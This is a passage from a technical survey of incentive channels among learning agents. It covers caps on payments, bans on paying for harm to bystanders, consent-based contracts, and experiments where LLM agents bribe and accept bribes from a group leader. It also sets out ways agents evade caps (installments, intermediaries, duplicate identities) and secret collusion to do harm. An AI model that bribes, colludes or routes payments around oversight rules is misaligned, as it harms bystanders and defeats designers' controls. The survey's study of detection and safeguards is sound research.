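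Unequal tokens also reduced cooperation. Two agents did well when both used tokens of 1 or both used tokens of 2, but worse when one used 1 and the other 2. Larger differences reduced cooperation more, and Altmann and colleagues describe the influence of the agent with the larger token as manipulative. This is a reason to give every agent the same cap, though their experiment fixed each token's size instead of letting agents choose any amount up to a limit.

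Kölle and colleagues had the agents adjust the token themselves. Each agent starts at 0.1 and changes its value in proportion to the smallest non-zero reward it has seen and to the relative change in its estimate of future reward. The agents then combine their values without revealing them to each other. With these methods, the tokens settled at about 0.7 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both agents cooperated in 73 to 83 percent of rounds, slightly less than with the best fixed token. A designer could similarly make a cap follow the scale of the rewards. However, an agent could report a false value to move the shared one, and this would be hard to trace because the individual values are private.

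### Caps tied to the recipient's own reward

A designer might instead limit each incentive to $k$ times the recipient's environment reward. The usual argument for this comes from research ethics, where undue inducement means offering people so much money that they accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A learning agent could have a similar problem, because if incentives are far larger than its environment reward, it will learn almost entirely from them and may stop responding to the losses its work brings.

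This kind of cap fails when agents most need a channel. B earns 0 when it idles and −2 when it cleans, so its limit is 0 for any $k$, and A cannot give it any reward. The cap would also have forbidden all the gifts that supported the cleaner in Kong and colleagues' version of Cleanup.

The cap also treats poor recipients worse than rich ones. Suppose two workers can each clean at a cost of 2, but one earns 10 a round from other work it can do at the same time and the other earns 1. With $k = 0.5$, A can pay the first up to 5 but the second only 0.5, so only the richer worker can be paid enough to cover the cost of cleaning. The cap protects the poorer worker from very large offers, but it also blocks every offer that worker would gain from accepting.

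Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change which acts this cap allows, which is an advantage over a fixed cap. However, adding a constant to all rewards does change which acts it allows. If we add 4 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector earns 1, so $k$ must exceed 1 to allow a payment that covers the cost of cooperating. If we add 10, the same agent earns 7 and $k$ only has to exceed 1/7. The cap also requires all the agents' rewards to be in the same units, which they are not if the designer rescales each agent's rewards separately.

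Willis and colleagues avoid these problems because their measure depends only on differences between payoffs, so neither scaling the payoffs nor adding a constant to them affects it. A cap could also be a multiple of what the recipient loses by doing the act. But such a cap cannot separate good acts from bad ones, because A can buy any act if the multiple is above 1 and none otherwise.

Evidence on learning agents gives little support to the worry about overpayment. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the recipient lost out because the incentives it received were less than its costs. A minimum payment set at the designer's estimate of the work's cost would have protected it better than any maximum.

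### Making promises in small steps

Caps can also limit how quickly agents make promises. Geffner and colleagues designed a protocol with a cap $\delta$ that uses small steps to prevent the strategic promises that Jackson and Wilkie found. It runs as follows.

1. Each player promises payments for any of the possible outcomes. It can promise them to other players or promise to destroy some of its own reward. For each outcome, its new promises can total at most $\delta$.
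2. The promises become public and binding, and the payoffs change accordingly.
3. Each player votes on whether to continue. If everyone agrees, they return to the first step.
4. If anyone votes to stop, the players choose their actions in the game as it now stands.

They illustrate it with this game:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
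| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose A, although both choosing B would give a total of 7. With a single round of unlimited promises, player 1 needs to promise player 2 only 1 if both choose B. Player 2 then gets −2 whether it stays with B or switches to A, so both choosing B becomes an equilibrium. Player 1 gets 9, and player 2 gets 2 less than in the original equilibrium.

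Now suppose $\delta = 1$. Player 1 promises player 2 another 1 for both choosing B in each of six rounds, and the payoffs for that outcome change as follows:

(10, −3) → (9, −2) → (8, −1) → (7, 0) → (6, 1) → (5, 2) → (4, 3)

The players then stop and both choose B. Player 1 cannot gain by stopping after the first promise to keep 9 for itself, because if anyone departs from the plan, all players stop making promises and choose A, which gives everyone 0. This fallback is believable because both choosing A is still an equilibrium. A player who alone switched away from A would lose 2, and one round of promises cannot change any payoff by enough to make up for that loss.

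The cap per round does not limit the total, which reaches 6 here, but a low limit on the total would do harm. Player 1 needs to promise only 1 to make it an equilibrium for both players to choose B, but player 2 does better than 0 only if the promises exceed 3. A total cap of 2 would therefore allow promises that hurt player 2 but none large enough to help it.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game with a suitable starting equilibrium. Let $\sigma$ be a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, and choose target payoffs $x_i$ that add up to the highest possible total and satisfy

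$$x_i > u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

For some cap $\delta > 0$, the protocol then has a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives each player exactly $x_i$. In such an equilibrium, the players' strategies are best responses even after any departure from the plan.

An equilibrium is non-degenerate if it meets two conditions. First, each player's unused actions must be strictly worse for that player than the ones it uses. Second, where players randomize, the equations that make them indifferent between their actions must have a unique solution, so that a small change in payoffs moves the probabilities only slightly. Under these conditions, a similar equilibrium remains as a fallback after players make small promises. Starting from such an equilibrium, players who can only destroy their own reward can still reach any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to it.

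The following game shows why the condition matters.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but a degenerate one, because each player would still get 5 by switching to B. The best total comes from both choosing C. Player 1 can promise to destroy $\delta$ if both choose A, and to pay player 2 $\delta$ if player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. B is then the best choice for both players, whatever the other does. Player 1 then stops the promises and gets 9, while player 2 falls from 5 to 2. If player 2 tries to save the old equilibrium by promising to pay player 1 $\delta$ when both choose A, player 2 does better by switching to B.

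This works however small $\delta$ is, so no cap protects player 2. Player 1 never pays either promise, and the total rises from 10 to 11, so the problem can't be detected from a record of payments or from total payoff. If both choosing A gave each player 5.5 instead, switching would mean a loss of 0.5, and a cap below 0.25 would make the protocol work.

The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to

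$$\frac{n\, U_{\max} A_{\max}}{\delta}$$

where $n$ is the number of players, $U_{\max}$ is the highest payoff in the original game, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Halving the cap can therefore double the length of the negotiation. The theorem does not give a practical value for $\delta$. Geffner and colleagues say that one could extract a value from the proof, but that it would usually be much smaller than necessary.

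Bad equilibria can also remain. In the worked game, the players could stop after the first round and both choose A. They might disagree about the split, since the theorem supports (6, 1) as well as (4, 3). Geffner and colleagues suggest that players agree on a default, such as equal shares of the gain. They argue that a bad equilibrium cannot be much worse than the original game, because any player can stop after one small round of promises. They assume in their proofs that everyone knows all the payoffs, and leave private information as an open problem.

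### Evading a cap by splitting payments

A giver can avoid a cap per payment by paying in installments. Suppose the cap is 0.25, and B discounts each later round by a factor of 0.9. Ten payments of 0.25, starting at once, are worth

$$0.25 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 1.63$$

to B, which is enough to buy dumping but not cleaning. With unlimited installments, the most A can offer for one act is the cap divided by $1 - \gamma$, or 2.5 here. B has to trust A to keep paying, unless somebody else holds the money.

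A cap on everything A gives in a round is harder to avoid. A can still pay for an occasional act in installments, but if it wants dumping every round, the installments overlap and soon reach the cap. A cap of 0.5 per round would let A buy dumping in at most about half the rounds. A budget per episode stops installments within the episode. Payments in later episodes would not influence an ordinary reinforcement learner, but they could influence an agent that remembers earlier episodes.

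A can also send money through other agents. If the cap applies to each pair of agents, A can pay B directly up to the limit and give more to D, who passes it on to B. In Lupu and Precup's replenished allowance, apples that an agent collected itself added to what it could give, but gifts it received did not. They chose this rule to avoid feedback loops, but it also stops agents from acting as intermediaries. It would not work for budget-balanced transfers unless the designer kept gifts separate from earnings.

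Duplicate identities are a problem wherever people can add their own agents. If every agent gets an allowance of 40, an owner with five copies can give 200. A cap proportional to the giver's earnings avoids this, because splitting the earnings among five copies leaves the combined limit unchanged. Duplicates can also undermine Geffner and colleagues' protocol. In the worked game with a cap of 1, an owner with three identities could promise player 2 a total of 3 for choosing B when player 1 chooses A. Player 2 would then get 1 by leaving the fallback, so the fallback would no longer be an equilibrium.

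To detect all these methods, a designer can start from the recipient, since the money has to reach it eventually. For an act $a$, the designer compares everything B receives over the next $H$ rounds, from any source, with what it receives after idling:

$$S_H(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H} g_{t+k} \,\Big|\, a_t = a\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H} g_{t+k} \,\Big|\, a_t = \text{idle}\Big]$$

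Here $g_{t+k}$ is the total that B receives in round $t+k$. In the installment example, $S_H$ for dumping is 2.5, ten times the cap, although no single payment breaks the rule. The designer should choose $H$ to match how far ahead B looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 rounds contain about 90 percent of the value of a permanent stream of payments. Scripting B to choose its acts at random in some test episodes also helps, because otherwise B may happen to dump when other agents are generous for unrelated reasons.

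This test misses money paid to a duplicate of B, so the designer also has to add up what all identities with the same owner receive. If ownership is unknown, agents that respond almost identically to the same observations, or that regularly pass on what they have just received, deserve a closer look. The test can also flag honest arrangements. If three harvesters each pay a cleaner 0.8, they spend a total of 2.4 on work that benefits them all, and automatically blocking combined payments above 1.5 would leave the river dirty.

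## Banning payments for harm to third parties

Rules about who funds a payment and how large it may be do not stop agent A from paying agent B to dump waste on agent C, because dumping costs B less than cleaning. To stop such bribes, a designer has to consider how the payments affect C.

### The harm condition

A payment rule sets out what a giver pays for each thing a recipient might do. The simplest ban allows a rule only if no bystander can expect to do worse with it than without it:

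$$D_k = V_k(\text{with the rule}) - V_k(\text{without the rule}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every bystander } k$$

This is the comparison used earlier for recipients. It needs the same retraining because C may also change its behavior, for instance by moving away from the waste.

In the cleaning example, the payment for dumping gives $D_C = -6$, so the ban blocks it. The payment for cleaning gives $D_C = 0$, so it remains available and is now A's best option.

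| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, A pays for Dump | just under 4 | just over 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Ban, A pays for Clean | just under 3 | just over 0 | 0 | 3 |

The ban leaves A about 1 worse off and spares C a loss of 6. It works only if A can still pay enough for cleaning, and with a cap of 1.5, A could not buy any. The ban also doesn't protect B, who is not a bystander, because a fine that forces B to clean leaves C at 0 and so passes the test.

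The designer should test all the payment rules together against the no-channel baseline. Suppose A and another harvester each offer B 1.1 to dump. Removing either offer would change nothing for C, because B would still dump to earn the other. Each rule would therefore pass if tested on its own.

### Where harm is hard to judge

A channel must allow or block a payment rule before anyone can observe all its results. If dumping harms C only once in a hundred rounds, twenty test rounds will show no harm about 82 percent of the time. A designer can train a model to predict C's losses, but A will then learn to choose acts whose harm the model underestimates, because those are the profitable acts that remain allowed.

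The condition is also strict when harm is uncertain. Suppose dumping hurts C one time in ten, for an expected loss of 0.6. The total from dumping is then 5 − 1 − 0.6 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 from cleaning, but the condition still forbids it.

C can also lose because of something B stops doing. Suppose that when B is otherwise idle, it keeps a grate clear, which saves C 2 a round. If A hires B to clean the river, nobody clears the grate and C loses 2. The total still rises by 1, but the condition forbids the payment. Whether the payment should be forbidden depends on B's duties. If clearing the grate is B's job, A is paying B to neglect it, which is a bribe. If B has no such duty, C has no claim on B's time, and A is only hiring an available worker.

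A giver can get around a ban on paying for dumping by paying for a harmless act that goes with it, such as standing beside C's field with an empty bucket. Blockchain bribes can work the same way. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built three programs that bribe validators, the participants who vote on new entries in the Ethereum blockchain. One program pays validators to leave. Any validator may leave, and one departure does little damage, but each increases the briber's share of the remaining votes. A filter that checks only the named act would miss such cases. The harm condition covers them because it depends on what happens to C after B responds to the payment.

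Small harms to many bystanders are hard to detect. Suppose a payment reduces each of 600 bystanders' value by 0.01, which again adds up to 6. If each bystander's value has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, detecting one bystander's loss would take about 80,000 runs with the channel and as many without it. Detecting the combined loss would take about 130 of each, provided the bystanders' values vary independently. The designer should therefore define groups of bystanders in advance and test each group's total, and also look for large losses to individual members. Some harms also appear only past a threshold. In Cleanup, ten payments could each be harmless alone but together lead to enough waste to end the harvest.

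Finally, some payments hurt a bystander who has no right to be protected from the loss. Suppose A and C both sell apples. When A pays for cleaning, its harvest grows and the price falls, so C loses 1. The condition forbids this payment, and would forbid most ordinary competition for the same reason. A designer can avoid this by counting only losses that C is entitled to be protected from, such as those caused by waste on its field. To separate the two kinds of loss, the designer can rerun the trained agents with the waste made harmless to C. Any loss that remains comes from competition. This requires a list of protected interests, but that list is likely to be shorter and harder to evade than a list of every act that might damage them.

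### A list, a veto or a charge

The channel can enforce the condition in three main ways: by refusing payments for listed acts, letting C veto payments, or charging the giver for the harm it causes. The table compares these when dumping is worth 5 to A, as before, and when it is worth 12. Cleaning is worth 5 in both cases.

| | Dumping worth 5 | Dumping worth 12 | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
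| No rule | Dump, total −2 | Dump, total 5 | Nothing |
| Ban on paying for Dump | Clean, total 3 | Clean, total 3 | Which acts do harm |
| Veto for C | Clean, total 3 | Dump, total 5, if A compensates C | Who the bystanders are |
| Charge of 6 for Dump | Clean, total 3 | Dump, total 5 | How large the harm is |

The list requires the least information but forbids dumping even when A could compensate C and still come out ahead. The veto allows such deals. But if C can veto every payment, it can also block the payment for cleaning unless A gives C most of the gain, so the veto should cover only payments likely to harm C.

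The charge does not have to be exact. When dumping is worth 5, A keeps just under 4 from dumping and just under 3 from cleaning, so any charge above 1 makes A prefer cleaning. If B could not clean, A would have no good alternative to dumping, and the charge would have to be about 4. The designer also has to decide who receives the money. If C receives it, C is no worse off, but it has a reason to exaggerate its losses or move into the path of the waste. If the channel keeps it, C has no such reason but still loses 6 whenever A dumps anyway.

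### Why private bargains can fail

It might seem that A, B and C could settle the matter among themselves if they could all pay each other. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, shows why one giver dealing separately with several recipients often reaches a bad outcome. The giver makes each recipient a public offer, and each recipient's payoff depends on what the others accept. Recipient $i$ accepts if it gets at least $u_i(0, x_{-i})$, its payoff from refusing while the others accept. The giver pays no more than it must, so it chooses the set of deals $x$ that maximizes

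$$W(x) - \sum_i u_i(0, x_{-i})$$

where $W$ is the total payoff of the giver and the recipients. If the deals do not affect anyone who refuses, the second term is constant and the giver maximizes the total. Otherwise, the giver also profits by making refusal worse. Segal proves that when deals harm those who refuse, the giver tends to make too many of them. When deals help those who refuse, it tends to make too few. These results hold when the total depends only on the combined size of the deals.

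In one of Segal's cases, a seller pays customers not to buy from a new rival. Suppose there are two customers, and the rival will enter the market only if both are free to buy from it. If it enters, each customer gains 3 from lower prices and the seller earns nothing. If it stays out, the seller earns 2 from each customer and the customers gain nothing. Leaving aside the rival's profit, the total is 6 with entry and 4 without.

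The seller can pay one customer just over 3 to sign and still keep almost 1. The other customer is then a bystander who loses 3, so the harm condition blocks the payment. But the seller may do better by offering both customers a contract for almost nothing. A customer who expects the other to sign gains nothing by refusing, so both may sign. Both customers are then recipients, so a condition that covers only bystanders does not count their combined loss of 6. The designer therefore also has to calculate $D_j$ for recipients, because otherwise a giver can evade the condition by making small deals with all its victims.

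Segal shows that the giver can reach the best total if its deal with each recipient can depend on how the others respond. The giver does this by threatening anyone who refuses its deal with the worst available outcome. In this example, the seller could charge each customer almost 3 to leave the market open, and threaten to sign up the other customer if one refuses. The total would be 6, and the seller would take nearly all of it as protection money.

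Secret offers cause a different problem. Suppose a supplier sells an ingredient to two firms, whose product sells at a price of $1 - X$ when they make $X$ in total. With no costs, the three together earn the most, 0.25, when $X$ is ½. But once one firm has bought ¼, the supplier and the other firm do best by trading ⅜, which lowers the first firm's profit. If each firm expects this, each buys ⅓ and the three earn only 0.22. Segal calls this inefficient, but notes that the term covers only the contracting parties. Consumers pay ⅓ instead of ½, so the outcome that is efficient for the contracting parties is worse for consumers.

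Competition between givers does not solve the problem either. In *Games Played through Agents*, Prat and Rustichini (2001) studied several givers who pay several recipients, each of whom cares only about its own action and the money it gets. Payments can produce cooperation when the givers' interests form a prisoner's dilemma. In another of their games, one giver, A, gains only if two workers both do a job, while a rival, E, gains if either refuses. Suppose A would gain 5 and E would gain 3. E would pay up to 3 for a single refusal, so A would have to pay each worker 3, for a total of 6, which is more than A would gain. No equilibrium then guarantees that both workers do the job, even though that outcome gives the larger total gain. Prat and Rustichini show that such an equilibrium exists only if E's gain is at most half of A's.

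The harm condition would not fix this game. If the workers would refuse the job without a channel, A's payments harm E, so the ban blocks them and the total stays at 3. If they would do the job anyway, the ban blocks E's payments and the total is 5. The ban therefore preserves the outcome that would have occurred without the channel, even if it is the worse one. A charge that made A pay E 3 whenever both workers did the job would work better. E would then have no reason to bid against A, and A would keep almost 2.

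### Paying a leader for leniency

A payment for leniency also harms bystanders, because when a free rider pays a leader not to fine them, the rest of the group loses the contributions that the fine might have enforced. Baltaji and Varshney studied this in 4,320 five-player games, including the Luna games described earlier. All the players in a game ran on the same model, except for any scripted player.

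Every player received 10 points a round, and each point put into the shared pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player. The leader stayed the same throughout, and nobody received the points it took in fines. The leader could accept a payment from a player and still fine that player.

Baltaji and Varshney compared games without payments, games in which members could pay the leader or each other, and games with payments and a scripted free rider. The free rider contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. They ran each version with and without disclosure, with weaker and stronger leaders, and with three sets of instructions. All leaders were told to maximize their own earnings. Some had no other instruction, some were also responsible for the group's earnings, and some had to put the group's earnings first when the two conflicted. They ran 20 games for each combination.

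Luna leaders fined free riders less if they offered money. Leaders who were responsible for both their own and the group's earnings did the same, fining free riders 0.4 on average with an offer and 2.1 without. Members who contributed something also received lower fines if they offered money.

The table shows how group earnings changed, in percent. Changes marked † could be due to chance.

| | Luna: own earnings | Luna: both | Luna: group first | Haiku: own earnings | Haiku: both | Haiku: group first |
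|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing payments, no disclosure | −8.4 | −5.9 | −5.5 | −11.5 | −3.7† | −3.7† |
| Allowing payments, disclosure | −20.2 | −11.4 | −8.4 | −6.6 | −1.5† | −1.5† |
| Adding the free rider, no disclosure | −14.8 | −16.3 | −18.6 | −17.6 | −16.9 | −2.6† |
| Adding the free rider, disclosure | −22.0 | −25.5 | −19.8 | −24.1 | −22.6 | −18.4 |

In the games without payments, which show the effect of a complete ban, Luna groups earned more whatever their leader's instructions. These games also prevented payments between ordinary members, so the experiment does not show whether banning only payments to the leader would have worked as well.

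The two models lost earnings in different ways. Luna members paid for leniency and contributed less. Few Haiku members offered their leaders money, and the leaders usually did not reward those who did. Yet when self-interested Haiku leaders could receive payments, they raised their fines by 26 percent without disclosure, and members contributed 16 percent less. A payment channel can therefore do damage even when agents rarely use it for bribes.

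#### Disclosure instead of a ban

Disclosure let every member see the others' past contributions, their offers to the leader, whether the leader accepted, and the fines. Disclosure is a natural alternative to a ban because it still allows honest payments, but it did not work in the Luna groups. When payments were possible, it lowered earnings by a further 7.3 percent under self-interested leaders and made no clear difference under the others. Members' offers quadrupled under self-interested leaders and tripled under the rest.

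Disclosure let members see that paying the leader worked. Under self-interested leaders, free riders whose offers went unpunished kept free riding and offering payments in 94 percent of cases with disclosure and 75 percent without it. When Luna leaders refused an offer, the member contributed 2.6 to 3.2 points more in the next round. This suggests that refusing payments helps, although the leaders chose which offers to refuse.

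Disclosure raised earnings by 9.1 percent in Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first. Average earnings in Luna groups were also slightly higher with disclosure when payments were impossible. Disclosure may therefore work better alongside a ban than in place of one.

The scripted free rider made matters worse. Some loss is inevitable when one member stops contributing. If each contributed point returns $\rho$ to all five players and the member used to contribute $\bar c$, average earnings per player fall by

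$$\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{5}\right)\bar c$$

even if nobody else changes their behavior. In Luna groups, the actual loss exceeded this by 2 to 9 percentage points of earnings without disclosure and by 11 to 17 points with it. Haiku groups also lost more than expected, except when the leader put the group first and there was no disclosure. With the free rider present, disclosure lowered earnings in every condition except Luna groups whose leader put the group first, where the change could be due to chance.

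Baltaji and Varshney did not run games with a free rider who offered no bribe, so these results do not separate the effect of the bribe from the effect of seeing someone contribute nothing. The Haiku results suggest that seeing a free rider matters, because contributions fell under some leaders even though the leaders generally kept fining. Disclosure also revealed contributions and bribes together. A designer could try showing members only the leader's decisions, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

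### The same game with people

Baltaji and Varshney adapted their game from an experiment with 274 people in Canada. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes the study, which Muthukrishna, Francois, Pourahmadi and Henrich published in 2017. Participants played in groups of four to seven, and the software picked a new leader at random each round. The leader could fine each member, accept a payment from them or do nothing. A leader who accepted a member's payment therefore could not fine that member, whereas Luna leaders chose whether to be lenient.

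Contributions fell by 25 percent when members could pay the leader. Some leaders could take three points from a member for every point they spent on fines, while others could take only one. The stronger leaders were about twice as likely to accept payments. When contributions brought low returns, stronger leaders raised contributions if payments were impossible but lowered them if payments were possible.

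Disclosure worked better here than in the Luna games, but only under some conditions. With strong leaders and low returns, showing everyone the leader's decisions and the members' anonymized contributions and payments recovered nearly all of the lost contributions. Disclosure also helped when returns were high, but the recovery was less complete. With weak leaders and low returns, full disclosure made no difference, and showing only the leader's own contribution lowered contributions further. Muthukrishna argues that people learn from disclosure what others do, so where bribery is normal, they mainly learn how much to pay.

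That explanation fits the Luna results too. But Baltaji and Varshney averaged their results over weak and strong leaders and over low and high returns, which could hide conditions in which disclosure helped. Unlike members of the human groups, members in their study also dealt with the same leader for the whole game and could learn who had paid.

Liu and Chen (2022), in *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, reach a more optimistic result with a mathematical model of the human game. In their model, successful strategies spread through a population. Cooperators offer the leader a bribe of size $h$ with probability $p$, defectors do so with probability $q$, and the leader accepts with probability $\gamma$. In groups of $N$, bribery changes the advantage of cooperating by

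$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,\gamma h\,(q - p)$$

In the model, bribery hurts cooperation only if cooperators bribe more often than defectors. If defectors bribe more, the bribes act as a tax on defection. But this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that paying a bribe does not reduce a player's expected fine. In the Luna games, free riders who offered money received much lower fines, so the model leaves out the main reason to bribe.

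### Bribes and penalties on blockchains

Blockchains show how bribery works among self-interested participants even when no learning is involved. In a proof-of-stake system, validators vote on new entries, and each vote's weight depends on how much of the system's currency the validator holds. An attacker can bribe validators to approve two conflicting records, which may let it spend the same money twice. If the attack succeeds, the currency loses value, which harms everyone who holds it. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues' programs pay such bribes automatically, so the briber and the validators do not need to trust each other.

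*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares bribes that pay validators for taking part in an attack, whether or not it succeeds, with bribes that pay only if it succeeds. Suppose the attack needs validators with a third of the votes and nobody has yet accepted a bribe. If the bribe pays for taking part, a small validator can collect the money without making the attack succeed, so it accepts, and honest behavior by everyone is not an equilibrium. If the bribe pays only on success, a small validator that accepts alone gets nothing, so honest behavior by everyone is an equilibrium. Under both kinds of bribe, everyone accepting is an equilibrium.

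An attacker with unlimited money could always offer more than honest validators earn, so Karakostas and colleagues limit its budget to a fraction of the value the attack would destroy. For bribes that pay for the misbehavior itself, they study two penalties, confiscating a misbehaving validator's deposit and denying it newly issued currency. Either can make honest behavior an equilibrium. Both require proof of misbehavior, which is easier to obtain when a validator signs two conflicting records than when it ignores a transaction.

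The penalties can still fail if everyone expects the attack to succeed. Suppose each validator's deposit is 10 tokens worth 1 each. If the others are honest, a validator that accepts a bribe loses a deposit worth 10. If all the others have accepted, the attack goes ahead whatever that validator does, and the token's price might fall to 0.2. The deposit is then worth 2, so, ignoring other rewards, a bribe of just over 2 is enough. The more damage the attack does to the price, the less it costs to keep everyone bribed. A deposit in a peer-incentive channel should therefore be in something whose value does not fall when the bribed act succeeds.

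A system can also pay agents to report bribes. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports a secret agreement to do harm receives a reward, and the system takes money from the deposits of the agents it identifies as participants. To discourage false accusations, an agent must also pay a deposit to make a report, and loses it if the report is invalid. In their experiments, the system performed about as well as it did without any collusion.

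In the cleaning example, B makes almost nothing from the bribe, so even a small reward would persuade it to report A. But B could also dump the waste, keep the bribe and then collect the reward, leaving C with the loss. The channel should therefore pay the full reward only for reports made before the act. A could also demand a deposit that B would lose by reporting, so the reward would have to exceed the deposit as well. Liu and colleagues identify both tactics as threats. They also assume the manager who receives the reports is honest, although an agent could try to bribe the manager just as members bribed the Luna leaders.

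## Requiring every party's consent

A ban on paying for harm protects C, but A can still fine B for not cleaning. B would be safer if it could refuse the fine, but LIO does not allow this. Under a consent rule, an incentive takes effect only after every agent whose reward it changes has agreed, and a refusal leaves the original game in place. $R_j$ is then 0 for each party, provided the others play as they would have without the channel. An agent that judges its prospects correctly will accept only if $D_j$ is at least 0.

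### How formal contracting works

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, added a consent stage to Markov games. A contract $\theta$ sets a transfer for each agent, which can depend on the state $s$ and on everyone's actions $a$. The transfers always add up to zero:

$$\sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0$$

The game then runs as follows.

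1. One agent, the proposer, chooses a contract from a set of allowed contracts.
2. The other agents each accept or reject it.
3. If all of them accept, the contract binds everyone, and agent i's reward at each step becomes $r_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a)$. If anyone rejects it, they play the original game.

A transfer may be negative, so a contract can contain fines. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a contract makes a player that defects pay 1.5 to the other player. If both defect, the fines cancel out.

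| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Row defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each player now gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does. Both prefer −1 to the −2 they would get without a contract, so the recipient accepts. Any fine above 1 would work.

The same fine is extortionate if only Row can impose it. Suppose Row collects 1.5 whenever Column defects but pays nothing for its own defections. Column then does best to cooperate and Row does best to defect, so Row gets 0 and Column gets −3. Column would be better off with mutual defection and no fine, so it would refuse this contract under a consent rule.

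Agreed fines are also harmless in the cleaning example. A could offer B 2.5 every round, with a fine of 3 for any round in which B does not clean. B gets 0.5 by signing and cleaning, −0.5 by signing and idling, and 0 by refusing, so it signs and cleans. A rule that allows only positive incentives would forbid this contract, even though B gains from it. Allowing agreed fines matters more in a game like Harvest, where agents need to leave some apples unpicked. Rewarding that restraint means paying every agent that shows it, while an agreed fine is charged only when an agent breaks the agreement.

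### Why the outcome is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in any fully observable Markov game with a rich enough set of allowed contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium with contracts maximizes total reward. Jackson and Wilkie's players could not always achieve this, even with unlimited promises.

The idea of the proof is to show that a proposer would never settle for less. Let $W^*$ be the highest total the agents could reach, and let $d_j$ be what agent j expects if someone rejects the contract. The proposer can write a contract that does two things:

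- It fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan, heavily enough that following the plan is always better.
- It adjusts the transfers so that each of the other agents ends up with $d_j + \varepsilon$, slightly more than it would get by rejecting.

The others accept, and the proposer keeps

$$W^* - \sum_j (d_j + \varepsilon)$$

If an equilibrium had a lower total $W$, the proposer would get at most $W - \sum_j d_j$, because no agent $j$ accepts less than $d_j$. The new contract gives the proposer more than this when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so the inefficient outcome cannot be an equilibrium.

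Full observation matters because a contract cannot impose a fine for an action that the channel does not detect. The contracts must also distinguish states and actions finely enough to single out each departure from the plan. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to games that agents can only partly observe. In these games, richer sets of contracts still lead to higher total reward, but the best outcome is no longer guaranteed.

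Christoffersen and colleagues point out that the outcome can be inefficient if several agents make proposals, because they can again make the strategic promises that Jackson and Wilkie described. According to the abstract of *Alternate contracts for side payments*, taking turns to make binding offers is in one sense more efficient than making them simultaneously.

A designer also has to decide whether agents vote at the same time or in turn. If two or more recipients vote at the same time, all of them rejecting a contract they would all like can be an equilibrium, because no single vote would change the result. Voting in turn avoids this. If everyone before it has accepted, the last voter knows that its vote is decisive, so it accepts a contract that benefits it, and the earlier voters can anticipate this.

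### Training agents to propose and vote

Learning agents find contracts hard to explore. A contract seems worthless until the agents have learned how to play under it, and they get little practice if they keep rejecting it. Christoffersen and colleagues deal with this by training in two phases, a method they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, they draw contracts at random and train the agents to play under each one. In the second, they keep the resulting policies fixed while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept.

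They tested MOCA in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, a public-goods game, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic simulation. In Harvest, the contract fined agents for picking apples when few other apples were nearby and divided the fine among the other agents. In Cleanup, it made the other agents pay any agent that cleared waste. Their charts show higher total reward with contracts than with gifting or separate training, in which each agent learns only from its own reward. They did not compare contracts with LIO.

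*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in this line of work bargain only over a parameter of a fixed contract. This makes the results of these experiments less informative about consent. The researchers had already decided to fine overpicking and reward cleaning. A proposer that could write any contract would have more ways to help the group and more ways to exploit it.

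Second, MOCA did not require unanimity when training larger groups, and counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. This makes learning easier, since four untrained agents voting at random would all accept a contract only one time in 16, while two would do so one time in four. But in a group of five, a contract that harms one agent and benefits the others would pass half the time, whenever the two chosen voters did not include the victim. A designer who uses this shortcut should restore the full vote before measuring whether consent protects anyone.

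### Voting on the whole contract

A right to refuse individual payments is much weaker than a right to refuse a whole contract. In Yamada's public-goods example, Row could refuse Column's payments and still commit to free riding by making its own promise of 1.5.

In Yamada's solution for two players, each player accepts payments only if the other has made exactly the planned promises. To support mutual contribution with a payoff of 2 each, both promise to pay the other 2 if they hold back while the other contributes. Row would then get 4 − 2 = 2 by holding back, no more than by contributing. If Row replaces this promise with its offer of 1.5, Column stops accepting Row's payments. Without payments, both players return to the original equilibrium and get 0. For three or more players, Yamada's proof also makes every promise depend on everyone accepting, but Yamada leaves open whether something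 simpler would work.

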